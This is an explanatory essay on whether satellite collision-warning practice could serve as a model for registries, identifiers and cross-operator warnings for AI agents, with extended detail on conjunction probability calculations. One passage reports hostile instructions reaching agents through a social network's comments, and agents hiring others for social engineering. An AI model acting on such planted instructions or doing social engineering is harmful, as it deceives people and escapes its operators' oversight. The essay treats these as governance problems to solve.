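# Shared registries and conjunction-style warnings for deployed AI agents

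## Satellite warnings, AI agents and the proposal to copy one for the other

Satellite operators, including competitors and rivals, exchange data about where their spacecraft are and where they are going, and they receive a message when another object is likely to pass close by. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems with little supervision. Their operators have no such exchange in general use, even though the agents work on the same websites, code and accounts. To copy the satellite arrangement, agent operators would give each agent an identifier, enter it in a shared registry, keep records of what it does, and warn one another of harm they can foresee. Whether that could work depends on how closely agents resemble satellites in a few specific respects.

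### Orbits, conjunctions and operators

An object in orbit is falling towards the Earth while moving sideways so fast that it keeps missing the ground. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, give speeds of 7.3 to 7.8 kilometres per second for low Earth orbit, the region nearest the ground, where about 85 percent of working satellites were flying in mid-2025. About 9 percent were in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above one place on the Earth's surface. Satellites don't need an engine to keep moving, and their paths are shaped by gravity, the drag of the thin upper atmosphere and the pressure of sunlight. Analysts can model all of these forces, so they can use radar and telescope observations to estimate where an object will be several days later. The estimate becomes less accurate the further ahead they look, and also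 when a satellite fires its thrusters.

Orbital debris typically strikes satellites at around 14 kilometres per second. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that at that speed a one-centimetre piece of aluminium releases as much energy as thirty grams of TNT, comparable to a small hand grenade. Fragments from the collision then threaten other satellites in the region, as they did after a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009.

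The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reports that about 15,800 satellites were working at the start of November 2026 and that surveillance networks were regularly tracking about 47,360 objects. The rest were dead satellites, rocket stages and fragments. Statistical models suggest that there are about 68,450 objects larger than ten centimetres, and 1.5 million pieces between one and ten centimetres, which are difficult to track with current sensors. *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026), maintained by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 17,316 active satellites and 35,163 catalogued objects for 26 November. The totals therefore depend on who keeps the list, even though instruments track the objects, and neither source explains the gap.

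By McDowell's figures, SpaceX's Starlink constellation accounts for 11,177 of the active satellites, nearly two thirds, and some 20,000 of the catalogued objects, well over half, cannot manoeuvre. So in many encounters only one object can move out of the way, and in others neither can.

A satellite's operator is the party that runs it and can change its course. A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects. NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) counts one whenever another object is due to enter a chosen safety volume around the protected satellite. US Space Force squadrons search for conjunctions by comparing predicted paths and issue a standard conjunction data message (CDM) for each one. NASA's introductory *Step 1* likens the CDM to the beeping of a car's back-up radar, which calls for care but does not mean that the driver is about to hit something. The operator,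 or a specialist working for it, then assesses the risk and decides whether to move; the Space Force does not order anyone to move in this process. If the other object is also a working satellite, the two operators settle the matter directly, often by email, as D'Amico and colleagues note.

### AI agents and the places where they meet

An agent consists of an AI model and the software around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. An agent asked to book a holiday might search for flights, compare them, find that the cheapest has sold out, and buy the next cheapest.

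Many agents can run on the same model at once. Each one, with its own user and history, is an instance. Instances of the same model can behave quite differently because they have different instructions and tools. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task, as commercial coding agents already do.

An agent's operator, like a satellite's, is the party that runs it and can change what it does, but the arrangement is more complicated for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the deployer, which runs the system and serves it to others, from the user, who gives it instructions. An AI company may be able to shut an instance down without knowing what the customer wants from it, while the customer knows the purpose but may have little control over the system. It is not obvious which of them should receive a warning.

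Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. They did find incidental contact. Agents working for different people in one organisation come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. If anything, this makes the satellite comparison more apt, because a conjunction is also usually an encounter between parties that have no other dealings with each other.

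Public code is one such meeting place. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, attributes 1,772,677 saved changes to AI agents in a snapshot covering December 2025 to April 2026. It attributes half of them to Anthropic's Claude Code. This shows that agents work in shared spaces on a large scale, but not that they encounter each other there.

Agents also exchange messages on Moltbook, a social network where they post and comment. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents how hostile instructions can reach an agent there through ordinary commenting and upvoting. Since many of these agents have tools and memory, such instructions could lead them to act outside the network, but the study does not establish how often harm results. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found marketplaces on Moltbook where agents hired other agents for jobs ranging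 from data collection to social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access).

The actions available to agents when they meet have also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of agent tools over sixteen months and found that the share of tools that alter an outside system, rather than only read from it, rose from 27 to 65 percent. Two agents can interfere with each other far more easily when they write to the same account than when they only read from it.

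Suppose one company's agent updates a component in a shared codebase, and another company's agent restores the old version because its tests now fail. The first agent treats the restored version as an error and updates it again. Both agents are doing their jobs, and the loop may run all night. This is an agent conflict, a foreseeable interaction between different operators' agents that would cause harm neither operator intends. Chan and colleagues cite an older case, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. When a single organisation runs every agent involved, it can intervene on its own. Reid and colleagues stress that failures between organisations may be beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls, and a warning system between operators would be built for these cases.

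### Visibility, registries and catalogues

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They assess three ways of getting it. Identifiers show that an agent is taking part in an interaction, or which agent it is. Real-time monitoring flags problematic behaviour as it happens. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls, so that investigators can later trace what went wrong. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting these measures immediately, and they warn that visibility is not enough by itself, since people harmed by an agent may have no power to intervene.

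Chan and colleagues' definition covers more than satellite tracking needs. A radar operator can warn of a close approach without knowing what either satellite is for, so the "why" in the definition has no counterpart in the orbital calculation. For agents it may be indispensable, because the same series of deletions could be routine maintenance or a disaster.

A registry lists what owners declare, while a catalogue lists what sensors observe, whether or not the owners cooperate. People use the words loosely, but the distinction determines what each list can be used for. Owners with something to hide can stay out of a registry or enter false information. A catalogue can still include what they own, but only if sensors can detect it, and it contains no information about the owners' intentions.

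Satellite warnings rely on both operators' reports and independent tracking. NASA's handbook advises operators to register each satellite with US Space Command, report whether it can manoeuvre, and submit an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions that includes planned manoeuvres. The military also uses radars and telescopes to catalogue every object it can track, including debris and the satellites of operators who share nothing. Space Force squadrons screen both the operator's ephemeris and the path implied by the sensor data, because the ephemeris accounts for planned manoeuvres and the sensors provide a check on where the satellite actually is.

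According to the handbook, no catalogue based on independent tracking exists yet for spacecraft around the Moon, so NASA compares operator-supplied ephemerides with one another. This works for operators who take part, but a spacecraft whose operator supplies no ephemeris does not appear in the comparison.

Lists of agents look more like the lunar arrangement than the one around the Earth, and they have more gaps. As SiliconANGLE (2026) described it at launch, Amazon's AWS Agent Registry records who built each of an organisation's agents, what it is for and how to call it, but it serves the organisation itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Who controls whether your AI agents can be found* reports that registries are developing separately and that none is comprehensive. The European Union's AI Act requires registration of a narrow class of high-risk systems. *Law at the Speed of AI*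 (2026) objects that this register does not link a system's conduct to its entry and probably leaves out most agents.

The coding census comes closest to a catalogue, since its compilers searched for agents rather than waiting for owners to report them. But it relies largely on traces such as signatures in messages and author names, so it can miss agents that leave none, whereas radar can detect a satellite even if its operator doesn't identify it. The census also identifies products, but a warning would have to reach the operator of a particular instance.

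### The argument in six premises

Most parts of a warning system for agents exist as separate proposals. They include the identifiers and logs in Chan and colleagues' paper. *Law at the Speed of AI* surveys several plans to register agents much as states register companies, and adds its own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes continuous monitoring of transactions and dependencies between agents inside a controlled environment. Incident reporting is the furthest along, because some of it is law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian statute that gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. These reports go to the government, rather than to the operators who may have to act, as a CDM does.

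*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) comes closer to the whole idea. It uses the system through which ships share their identity, position and course as a model for unique agent IDs, registries and central incident reporting. It is a short opinion piece and does not work out who would warn whom, or about what. Non-exhaustive searches up to December 2026 found no published design that combines all the parts on the satellite model.

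With no finished design to assess, the case for one is best set out as an argument. It needs six premises.

1. Others can tell each agent apart and tie it to an answerable party. At present they often cannot: *Global Agent Registry and Resolution*, a request for standards work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), complains that any service can claim to be any agent.
2. Outsiders can observe the agent's activity, or its operator reliably discloses it. A deployer can in principle see everything that goes in and out of an agent, and the provider of a tool sees only the requests made to that tool. A rival operator may see neither.
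3. Someone can predict harmful interactions in time. Satellite screening looks about a week ahead. Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene.
4. An alert reaches someone able and authorised to act on it, whether a person or an automated system with permission to pause the agent.
5. Rivals have reason to share, even though a record of what an agent does may give away what its operator is planning.
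6. The registry does not do more harm than it prevents. Chan and colleagues caution that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents might amount to information about the person.

Some of these premises can fail without defeating the whole proposal. Even if nobody can predict conflicts between agents, operators could still tell one another about harm that is under way or past, and the logs would still help investigators. A late alert is more useful for agents than for satellites. A satellite collision is over in an instant and the fragments may stay in orbit for decades, whereas an agent's mistake may continue for hours and someone may be able to undo part of it. Failures of identity are harder to work around, because nobody would know where to send an alert about an agent that can't be traced. The premise about harm becomes harder to satisfy as the others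 are met, because a more complete and accurate registry is more useful to a thief, a competitor or a government that wants to watch the people behind the agents.

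## How a satellite collision warning is produced

A collision warning begins with a radar or telescope observation, and several calculations turn that observation into the message an operator receives. Each step introduces some error, and the warning is useful only because analysts can estimate how large the error is.

### From sensor readings to a catalogue

Most of the readings come from the US Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. The orbital-safety specialist Matthew Hejduk explains in his testimony to a US House subcommittee, *Statement of Dr. Matthew Hejduk*, that tracking in low orbit usually requires radar, and that observing an object on different parts of its orbit takes many sites. Most of these sensors also have other duties, so analysts cannot simply order another reading of a worrying object. According to NASA, staff sort objects into priority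 categories and send each sensor a list, and the sensor's software works out which requests are feasible. Bad weather, equipment faults and more urgent tasks can leave an object without new readings for a while.

A single reading shows roughly where an object was at one moment, so orbit-fitting software combines many readings to find the path that best fits them, given the known forces. It produces a state, which is the object's position and velocity, and a covariance, which describes numerically how uncertain that state is in each direction. For position, the covariance can be pictured as an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, that probably contains the object. The ellipsoid is usually longest along the direction of travel, because even a small error in speed puts the object further and further ahead of or behind its predicted position.

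More readings shrink the uncertainty ellipsoid, but with diminishing returns. For a well-tracked object, the uncertainty falls roughly with the square root of the number of readings, so halving it takes about four times as many. Hejduk therefore recommends seeking extra data for objects that sensors rarely observe.

The fitted orbits form the catalogue, which exists in two versions. The public version consists of "two-line elements", short sets of numbers that anyone can use to make a quick, rough prediction. It has no usable covariance, and NASA advises against using it for collision warnings. The precise version includes covariances, but the United States shares it in bulk with only a few of its own agencies.

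Operators add their own ephemerides. An operator knows how its spacecraft is built, so its ephemeris can be much more accurate than a path based on outside tracking, though it can also be less accurate. At the time of Hejduk's testimony, the military accepted these files without checking their quality, and he described some as quite good and others as poor.

### Screening a billion pairs

The next step is to predict each object's path and look for close approaches. A set of n objects contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to about 1.1 billion for the 47,360 objects in ESA's count. About 620 million of those pairs include at least one working satellite, and checking them minute by minute for a week would take more than six trillion comparisons. Nearly all of that work would be wasted, because the two objects in most pairs cannot come close to each other.

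Simple filters remove most pairs of objects. The one that takes the least computation compares altitudes. If the lowest point of one object's orbit is well above the highest point of the other's, the two cannot collide. For example, this filter rules out a collision between satellites in circular orbits at 550 and 800 kilometres. A discarded rocket stage that travels between 300 and 30,000 kilometres passes through both altitudes, so it still has to be checked against both satellites.

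The software then compares the orbits of the remaining pairs. Each orbit lies in a plane through the Earth's centre, so two different planes cross along a line, and the objects can come close only near that line. The software measures the gap between the two orbits there. If the gap is small enough, it checks whether both objects will be there at about the same time. Objects in nearly the same plane need a separate check, since their paths may run close together for much of an orbit. All the filters need a margin for error and must account for planned altitude changes.

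For the surviving pairs, the software moves a screening volume along the protected satellite's predicted path and records every object that enters it. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) uses conjunctions from a volume measuring 0.5 kilometres vertically, 17 along the direction of travel and 20 sideways. This is far larger than any satellite, so the volume catches many harmless passes. Even a good search may miss some close approaches. The Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Screening Testset Users Guide* (2026), written for developers testing their screening software, includes reference answers from a validated tool but does not guarantee that they contain every close approach.

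Space Force staff screen for close approaches about every eight hours. They compare catalogue orbits with the full catalogue, then operators' ephemerides with the full catalogue, and finally the ephemerides with one another. Only the last comparison can reveal that two operators have each planned a manoeuvre that would bring their satellites together. An operator whose file just misses one run may wait up to 16 hours for the result, according to NASA, so operators have to submit their plans well before carrying them out.

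### What the message contains

The CDM format is an international standard, *Conjunction Data Message* (2013), which space agencies agreed on through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). Its main fields fall into a few groups.

| Part of the CDM | Main contents | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Message details | Sender, time of creation, message number | Check whether a newer message has replaced it |
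| Encounter | Time of closest approach, miss distance, relative speed | See when the objects will pass and how closely |
| Objects | Catalogue numbers, names, operator contacts, ability to manoeuvre | Find out whom to contact and which object could move |
| States | Position and velocity of each object at closest approach | Reconstruct the geometry of the pass |
| Covariances | Uncertainty of each state | Calculate the probability of collision |
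| Tracking details | Amount and age of the tracking data, assumptions about drag | Judge whether the prediction is good enough to act on |

A CDM may also include a probability of collision. One conjunction usually produces a series of messages, because each new screening can change the predicted distance and the uncertainty.

### Calculating the probability of collision

Analysts cannot judge the danger from the predicted miss distance alone. A predicted miss of 200 metres is comfortable if they know both positions to within a few metres, but worrying if the error could be a few hundred metres. The probability of collision, the estimated chance that two objects will hit each other in a given conjunction, accounts for both the distance and the uncertainty. Hejduk and colleagues trace the standard calculation to work for the Space Shuttle programme in 1992.

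The calculation reduces a three-dimensional problem to two dimensions. At a relative speed of 14 kilometres per second, an object crosses a danger zone 20 metres wide in about 1.4 milliseconds, so both paths are practically straight during the crossing. The risk of collision then depends on where the object passes the protected satellite, not exactly when. Analysts can therefore work in the plane at right angles to the relative motion, called the encounter plane.

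They place the protected satellite at the centre of this plane. Around it they draw a circle whose radius is the combined size of the two objects, treating each as a ball. They then combine the two position uncertainties into one and centre it on the point where the second object should cross the plane. The probability of collision is the share of this combined uncertainty that falls inside the circle:

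P = 1/(2πσxσy) · ∬ exp(−½[(x − mx)²/σx² + (y − my)²/σy²]) dx dy, taken over all points where x² + y² ≤ R²

Here P is the probability of collision, and x and y are coordinates in the encounter plane, measured along the long and short axes of the uncertainty ellipse. R is the combined radius of the two objects. The predicted miss is mx in the x direction and my in the y direction, so the miss distance is √(mx² + my²). σx and σy are the standard deviations of the combined position error in x and y, and "exp" is the exponential function. The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

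The objects are usually much smaller than the uncertainty. In that case the probability density, the expression inside the integral together with the factor in front of it, hardly changes across the circle. Analysts can take its value at the centre and multiply by the circle's area, πR². The π cancels, which leaves:

P ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp(−½(mx²/σx² + my²/σy²))

In the approximation, R² is in the numerator because larger objects make a larger target. Larger errors spread the same total probability over a wider area, which lowers its density. The exponential reduces the result when the predicted miss is large compared with the likely error.

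The two-dimensional method is less reliable for slow encounters because the paths may curve or the uncertainty may change during the pass. NASA has been validating a three-dimensional method for these encounters. *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025) explains that NASA and the US Department of Defense (DoD) may calculate different values for the same approach because they use different data, and that neither value is wrong.

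### How poor tracking can make a dangerous pass look safe

Suppose the combined radius R is 10 metres, the predicted miss distance d is 200 metres and the uncertainty σ is the same in both directions. The approximation then becomes P ≈ R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²)). Many operators act when the probability P exceeds 1 in 10,000.

| Uncertainty σ | R²/(2σ²) | exp(−d²/(2σ²)) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
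|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.000335 | About 7 in a million | No |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.135 | About 7 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.98 | About 5 in 100,000 | No |

The probability is low at both ends of the table. At 50 metres, the predicted distance is four times the typical error, which is good evidence of a miss. At 1,000 metres, the data give very little evidence either way, and the probability is low because the second object could be almost anywhere within a few kilometres and a circle 20 metres across covers only a tiny part of that area. The probability peaks at about 9 in 10,000, when σ is about 141 metres. Beyond that point, worse tracking lowers the probability, an effect known as probability dilution.

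Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If the cars are known to be at opposite ends, they are certainly not side by side. If they are only known to be somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but only because there are so many spaces, not because anyone has shown that they are apart.

Suppose the two satellites really are going to collide. With an uncertainty of 1,000 metres, the predicted miss could be 200 metres, 1,500 metres or even zero. A predicted miss of zero gives the highest possible collision probability, which is still only 5 in 100,000, half the usual threshold. For objects of this size, no predicted miss could trigger action until the uncertainty fell below about 707 metres.

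Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that this has a deeper cause. The satellites will either collide or miss, and the uncertainty comes from the analysts' limited knowledge, not from randomness in the satellites' paths. But probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the calculation does not assign to "collision" goes to "no collision", even if the data are too poor to support either.

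The theorem applies to any method that represents ignorance about a fixed quantity with an ordinary, smooth probability distribution. For every such method, there is some false statement that will almost always come out as almost certain. The proof uses a region around the true value that is so small that hardly any of the probability falls inside it. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is therefore false but receives nearly all the probability. In many fields a region that small wouldn't matter, but for satellites it may be the circle in which they collide.

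Balch and colleagues then calculated how often a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA analysts had used to mark high-risk events, would flag a head-on collision. It caught 91.2 percent of collisions when the uncertainty was ten times the combined radius, 64.8 percent at twenty times, and none above about 34 times. By the same reasoning, the usual, lower threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch none above about 71 times the radius. In the example above, it would catch a head-on collision 98 percent of the time at an uncertainty of 100 metres, but only half the time at 500 metres.

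These detection rates are for a single prediction, but operators receive several a day. If tracking improves between predictions, a later one should reveal a real collision course that an earlier one missed. The remaining risk comes mainly from objects that sensors observe too rarely for the uncertainty to shrink before operators have to decide whether to act.

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw an ellipsoid around each predicted position, large enough to contain the object with a chosen level of confidence, and manoeuvre whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. If the covariance describes the errors accurately, this caps the long-run collision rate at a level the operator chooses. An overlap shows only that a collision is possible, so an operator with several days left before the predicted approach can first ask for more tracking.

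Practitioners have objected mainly to the extra manoeuvres the overlap rule would require. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low collision probability based on poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. But they argue that an operator should stay on course unless the data give a positive reason to move, because manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and carry risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster. They examined events with diluted probabilities among the conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. Two days before closest approach, an operator using the ordinary threshold would have acted on 48 of these events, while one using a version of the overlap rule would have acted on 364. Across the three decision times they tested, the overlap rule flagged six to ten times as many events as the ordinary threshold.

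They also tested a compromise, which reduces the uncertainty in the calculation until the collision probability peaks, then uses that peak value. In the worked example, this would raise the probability from 5 in 100,000 to about 9 in 10,000. The compromise roughly doubled the number of diluted events that called for action. They judged that increase manageable at the time, but not once new radars had enlarged the catalogue.

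They also argue that satellites already fly among huge numbers of fragments too small to track, so an ambiguous conjunction adds little to a risk that operators accept every day. This argument is weaker than the one about the burden on operators, because being unable to avoid one risk is no reason to ignore another that they could easily reduce. The figures for the overlap rule are more persuasive because they show that reducing the risk would not be easy.

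Statisticians mostly accept that the usual collision probability can mislead, but they disagree about why and how to fix it. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) simulated satellites that were only just on a collision course. As the measurements became noisier, the standard calculation gave a higher probability of a miss. Cunen et al. recommend using a confidence distribution instead, which summarizes the data so that, over many uses, its confidence levels match how often it is right. In their simulation, it wrongly gave more than 95 percent confidence in a miss in only 5 percent of cases.

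Elkantassi and Davison argue in *Space Oddity?* (2021) that dilution is not a paradox, because the true probability is either zero or one and the usual figure is an estimate that moves towards the right answer as the data improve. They find that this estimate tends to be too low. There is more room outside the true distance than inside it, so measurement errors push the estimated crossing point outwards more often than inwards. In one simulated near miss, the formula gave about 1 in 1,000 at the true crossing point, but about a quarter of the estimates from noisy data fell below 1 in 10,000. They prefer to estimate the miss distance, with a range of plausible values, and test whether it is below a safe limit.

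NASA still recommends the probability of collision as the main measure, but allows operators to use more cautious methods. A low probability calculated from poor data does not prove that a satellite is safe.

### When to act on a warning

The common threshold for acting, a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, is a compromise between safety and disruption. NASA describes it as widely accepted and suggests 1 in 100,000 for missions that want more caution. It also recommends acting whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the two objects' combined radius, whatever the probability. If an operator has more risky conjunctions than it can handle, NASA would allow a threshold ten times looser for those where a collision would create little debris.

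SpaceX's threshold for acting on a Starlink conjunction is 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower than the common threshold. All three cases in the worked example would exceed it, including the one with good evidence of a miss. When a NASA mission manoeuvres, the recommended aim is to reduce the collision probability to about 3 in a million or less. A conjunction that NASA would regard as resolved could therefore still have a probability ten times SpaceX's threshold.

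A low threshold gives some protection against dilution. With a combined radius of 10 metres, a prediction can exceed SpaceX's threshold as long as the uncertainty is below about 13 kilometres, compared with 707 metres for the common threshold. But a low threshold also leads to more manoeuvres, nearly all of which will turn out to have been unnecessary. Balch and colleagues also point out that no fixed threshold catches the same share of collisions at every level of data quality.

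The decision also depends on timing. Screening usually finds a conjunction in low orbit about a week ahead, when the uncertainty may be measured in kilometres. As the approach nears, errors in the prediction have less time to grow, and sensors may have added new readings. If the predicted miss in the worked example stayed at 200 metres while the uncertainty shrank from 1,000 to 50 metres, the probability would rise from 5 in 100,000 to about 9 in 10,000 and then fall to 7 in a million. If the objects were really going to collide, the probability would keep rising towards one.

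*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) illustrates dilution with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Although the asteroid did not change course, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose to about 3 percent in February 2025 as astronomers narrowed down its path, and then dropped almost to zero.

An operator who waits will often find that no manoeuvre is necessary. But a late manoeuvre has to be larger, because the satellite has less time to drift away from its old path. Hejduk and colleagues say that operators usually decide about two days before closest approach. The uncertainty may still be too large then to tell whether a manoeuvre is necessary.

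In low orbit, drag makes the wait less useful. Drag from the thin air lowers a satellite into a faster orbit, so an error in the estimated drag becomes a growing error in the satellite's predicted position along its path. Solar storms heat and expand the upper atmosphere, which increases drag in ways that are hard to forecast. NASA recommends new ephemerides three times a day for satellites that come below 500 kilometres, and once a day for others in low orbit. Hejduk and colleagues treat reasonably stable space weather as a condition for manoeuvring, because a manoeuvre based on an unreliable prediction could increase the danger.

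An unannounced manoeuvre can make the prediction completely wrong even when the calculated uncertainty is small. The covariance describes errors in tracking and modelling a known path, and does not account for an operator's decision to take another path.

### What makes the prediction possible

Analysts can predict orbits because the same known physics governs a dead satellite, a loose bolt and a rival's spacecraft. They need to know an operator's intentions only when a satellite is going to manoeuvre, because they cannot predict its path without that information.

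Analysts can also check their uncertainty estimates by comparing an object's predicted position with where sensors later find it. If the errors are larger than the covariance implied, they can adjust the covariance. Hejduk calls realistic uncertainty estimates one of the hardest problems in the field and says they are rarely done well. The dispute about false confidence depends on both sides being able to calculate how often a method would miss a collision.

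Finally, operators agree on the harm they are trying to avoid, even if they disagree, as NASA and SpaceX do, about how much risk to accept. Hejduk and colleagues quote a definition under which a collision occurs when the miss distance is no greater than the combined radius of the two objects. This definition applies whether or not the operators explain their missions or accept each other's rules.

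## What counts as one satellite, and what counts as one agent

If a collision warning identifies the wrong satellite, it goes to someone who cannot move the right one. Warnings about AI agents would also have to identify the right agent, which is harder. A satellite is a single object that nobody can duplicate, but a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes, change half of them and delete the rest.

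### How a satellite gets a number and an owner

The US military gives every object in its catalogue a permanent number, such as 25544 for the International Space Station. Each object also has an international designator that records its launch. The station's is 1998-067A, which marks the first piece catalogued from the 67th launch of 1998. Small satellites released from the station get the same prefix with different letters. Fragments of the two satellites that collided in 2009 carry the prefixes of the original launches, so anyone can trace a fragment back to its launch.

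The Registration Convention, a United Nations treaty in force since 1976, settles who is responsible for an object, which neither number does. It requires a launching state to enter each object in a national register and to tell the UN the state or states involved, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic shape of the orbit and the object's general function. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, which have to agree which of them will register it. Under a separate treaty of 1972, launching states are liable for damage their objects do on the ground, and for damage in orbit if they were at fault.

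According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, states have registered nearly nine in ten satellites and other spacecraft. They often file late, sometimes months after a launch, because the Convention asks for entries only "as soon as practicable". The entries can also be vague. Russia has registered many satellites with the same phrase about assignments for its Ministry of Defence.

These faults do little harm to collision warnings. The register identifies a government rather than a control room, and the Space Force gets contact details from operators. Radar also tracks satellites that no state has registered. However, the faults make it harder to hold someone responsible after an accident.

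Satellites are harder to tell apart when one rocket releases many of them. In December 2018 an American rocket released 64 small satellites on one flight, and weeks later many still had no confirmed identity in the public catalogue. Radar could track the objects, but it could not show which was which, because most were small boxes of similar size that had separated within a short time. Operators can help by sharing the planned order of release and the positions their satellites transmit by radio. Analysts can also match the changing frequency of a satellite's radio signal to one of the tracked paths. Until someone identifies an object, nobody knows which operator to warn about it.

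The match between a catalogue number and a satellite lasts because the satellite moves along a continuous path that sensors can pick up again. The number still refers to the right object even if the operator loads new software or sells the satellite. New software doesn't change the object's position or size, which are what the collision calculation needs.

### An identifier for each running instance

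*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an equivalent for AI might contain. It defines an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. The attributes are any other information that could help someone deal with that instance, such as its deployer's name, its safety certificates, past incidents, or the other instances it has started. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which several of the same people wrote, raised the idea more briefly.

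The unit is the instance, identified by an initial user and a context window, the text the model is working from. One continuous chat session is roughly one instance. An attacker may hijack one session and leave the others on the same model untouched, and existing labels don't show this. A user account is too coarse because it covers everything that one person's agents do. An API token, the string a program presents to gain access to a service, is too local because it usually identifies a user or device to that service alone.

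They illustrate the difference with an agent that recommends films and products across many websites. It malfunctions and begins to flood discussion forums with messages. Each forum can revoke the agent's token, but the agent can carry on elsewhere, and no single forum can see the whole pattern. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, several services can report it to the deployer, who can recognise that the complaints concern one instance and shut it down. Of their scenarios, this is the closest to a warning between operators, though they acknowledge that the deployer may not respond.

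The suggested identifier has the form system:instance. All instances of a system share the first half, and the second half is unique to each instance. The proposal's starting set of attributes is a document describing the system, a database of its incidents, and links to ancestor instances, from which an instance came, and descendant instances, which came from it. The links work rather like the launch prefix on a piece of debris. Analysts can often work out where a fragment came from by tracing its orbit backwards, but nobody can trace an agent that way, so a deployer has to record the link when the instance starts.

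Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Services might slow down agents that show no ID, but should still let them in.

### Three ways to misuse an ID

Suppose an agent is deleting files in a shared codebase, and its ID names Company A as the deployer. A rival wants to warn Company A but first needs to know whether the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that could mislead the rival.

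In *tampering*, an attacker alters a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, perhaps by replacing the contact address. TLS, the encryption that already protects most web traffic, guards against this because the recipient's software would detect the change.

In *ID spoofing*, an attacker invents an ID and pretends that Company A issued it. Company A can prevent this by signing its IDs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, as long as a trusted third party has confirmed that the public key belongs to Company A.

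In *instance spoofing*, an attacker takes a real ID from one of Company A's agents and attaches it to the attacker's own agent. Signing the ID alone doesn't prevent this, because the ID carries Company A's real signature. The ID also has to be bound to what the agent produces. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for tying a record of origin to a particular piece of content. If the deployer signs the ID and the output together, an attacker cannot move the ID to a different output without invalidating the signature.

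These defences show that a particular party issued the ID for a particular instance, but the information in the ID may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. An operator could also lend a valid ID to somebody else's agent. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show that the system failed, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

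### Cases that strain the definition

A user who dislikes a reply can often press a button to get another. Under the definition in *IDs for AI Systems*, this creates a new instance. The two instances share a history up to that reply, but if the user continues with both, one may send an email that the other has no record of, and a complaint should reach the one that sent it. The definition also produces a huge number of identifiers that nobody will ever look up. A deployer could keep most of them out of sight by showing an identifier only when an instance contacts an outside service.

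A thousand copies of a purchasing agent, each dealing with a different supplier, are a thousand instances. Counting them separately lets the operator stop one that goes wrong and leave the other 999 running. But if the fault lies in instructions that all the copies received, a warning about one applies to all of them. The first half of the identifier is too broad to pick out this group, because it also covers every other customer of the same system. Chan and colleagues allow for attributes that apply to a group, such as incidents involving all instances with a certain kind of instruction. A warning service would need to use such groups regularly, whereas the collision calculation handles satellites two at a time even when they share a design.

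Users can also make copies that the deployer does not recognise. If someone pastes an old conversation into a new session, the deployer will assign a new identifier with no link to the old one. The deployer could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

Changes to an agent raise the question of when its old identifier should stop applying. In one scheme, a system gets a new identifier when its underlying model is replaced. It also gets one when the model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a customer's own data, and that identifier links to the old one. A saved conversation keeps its identifier when the user reopens it, because its history helps explain the agent's behaviour.

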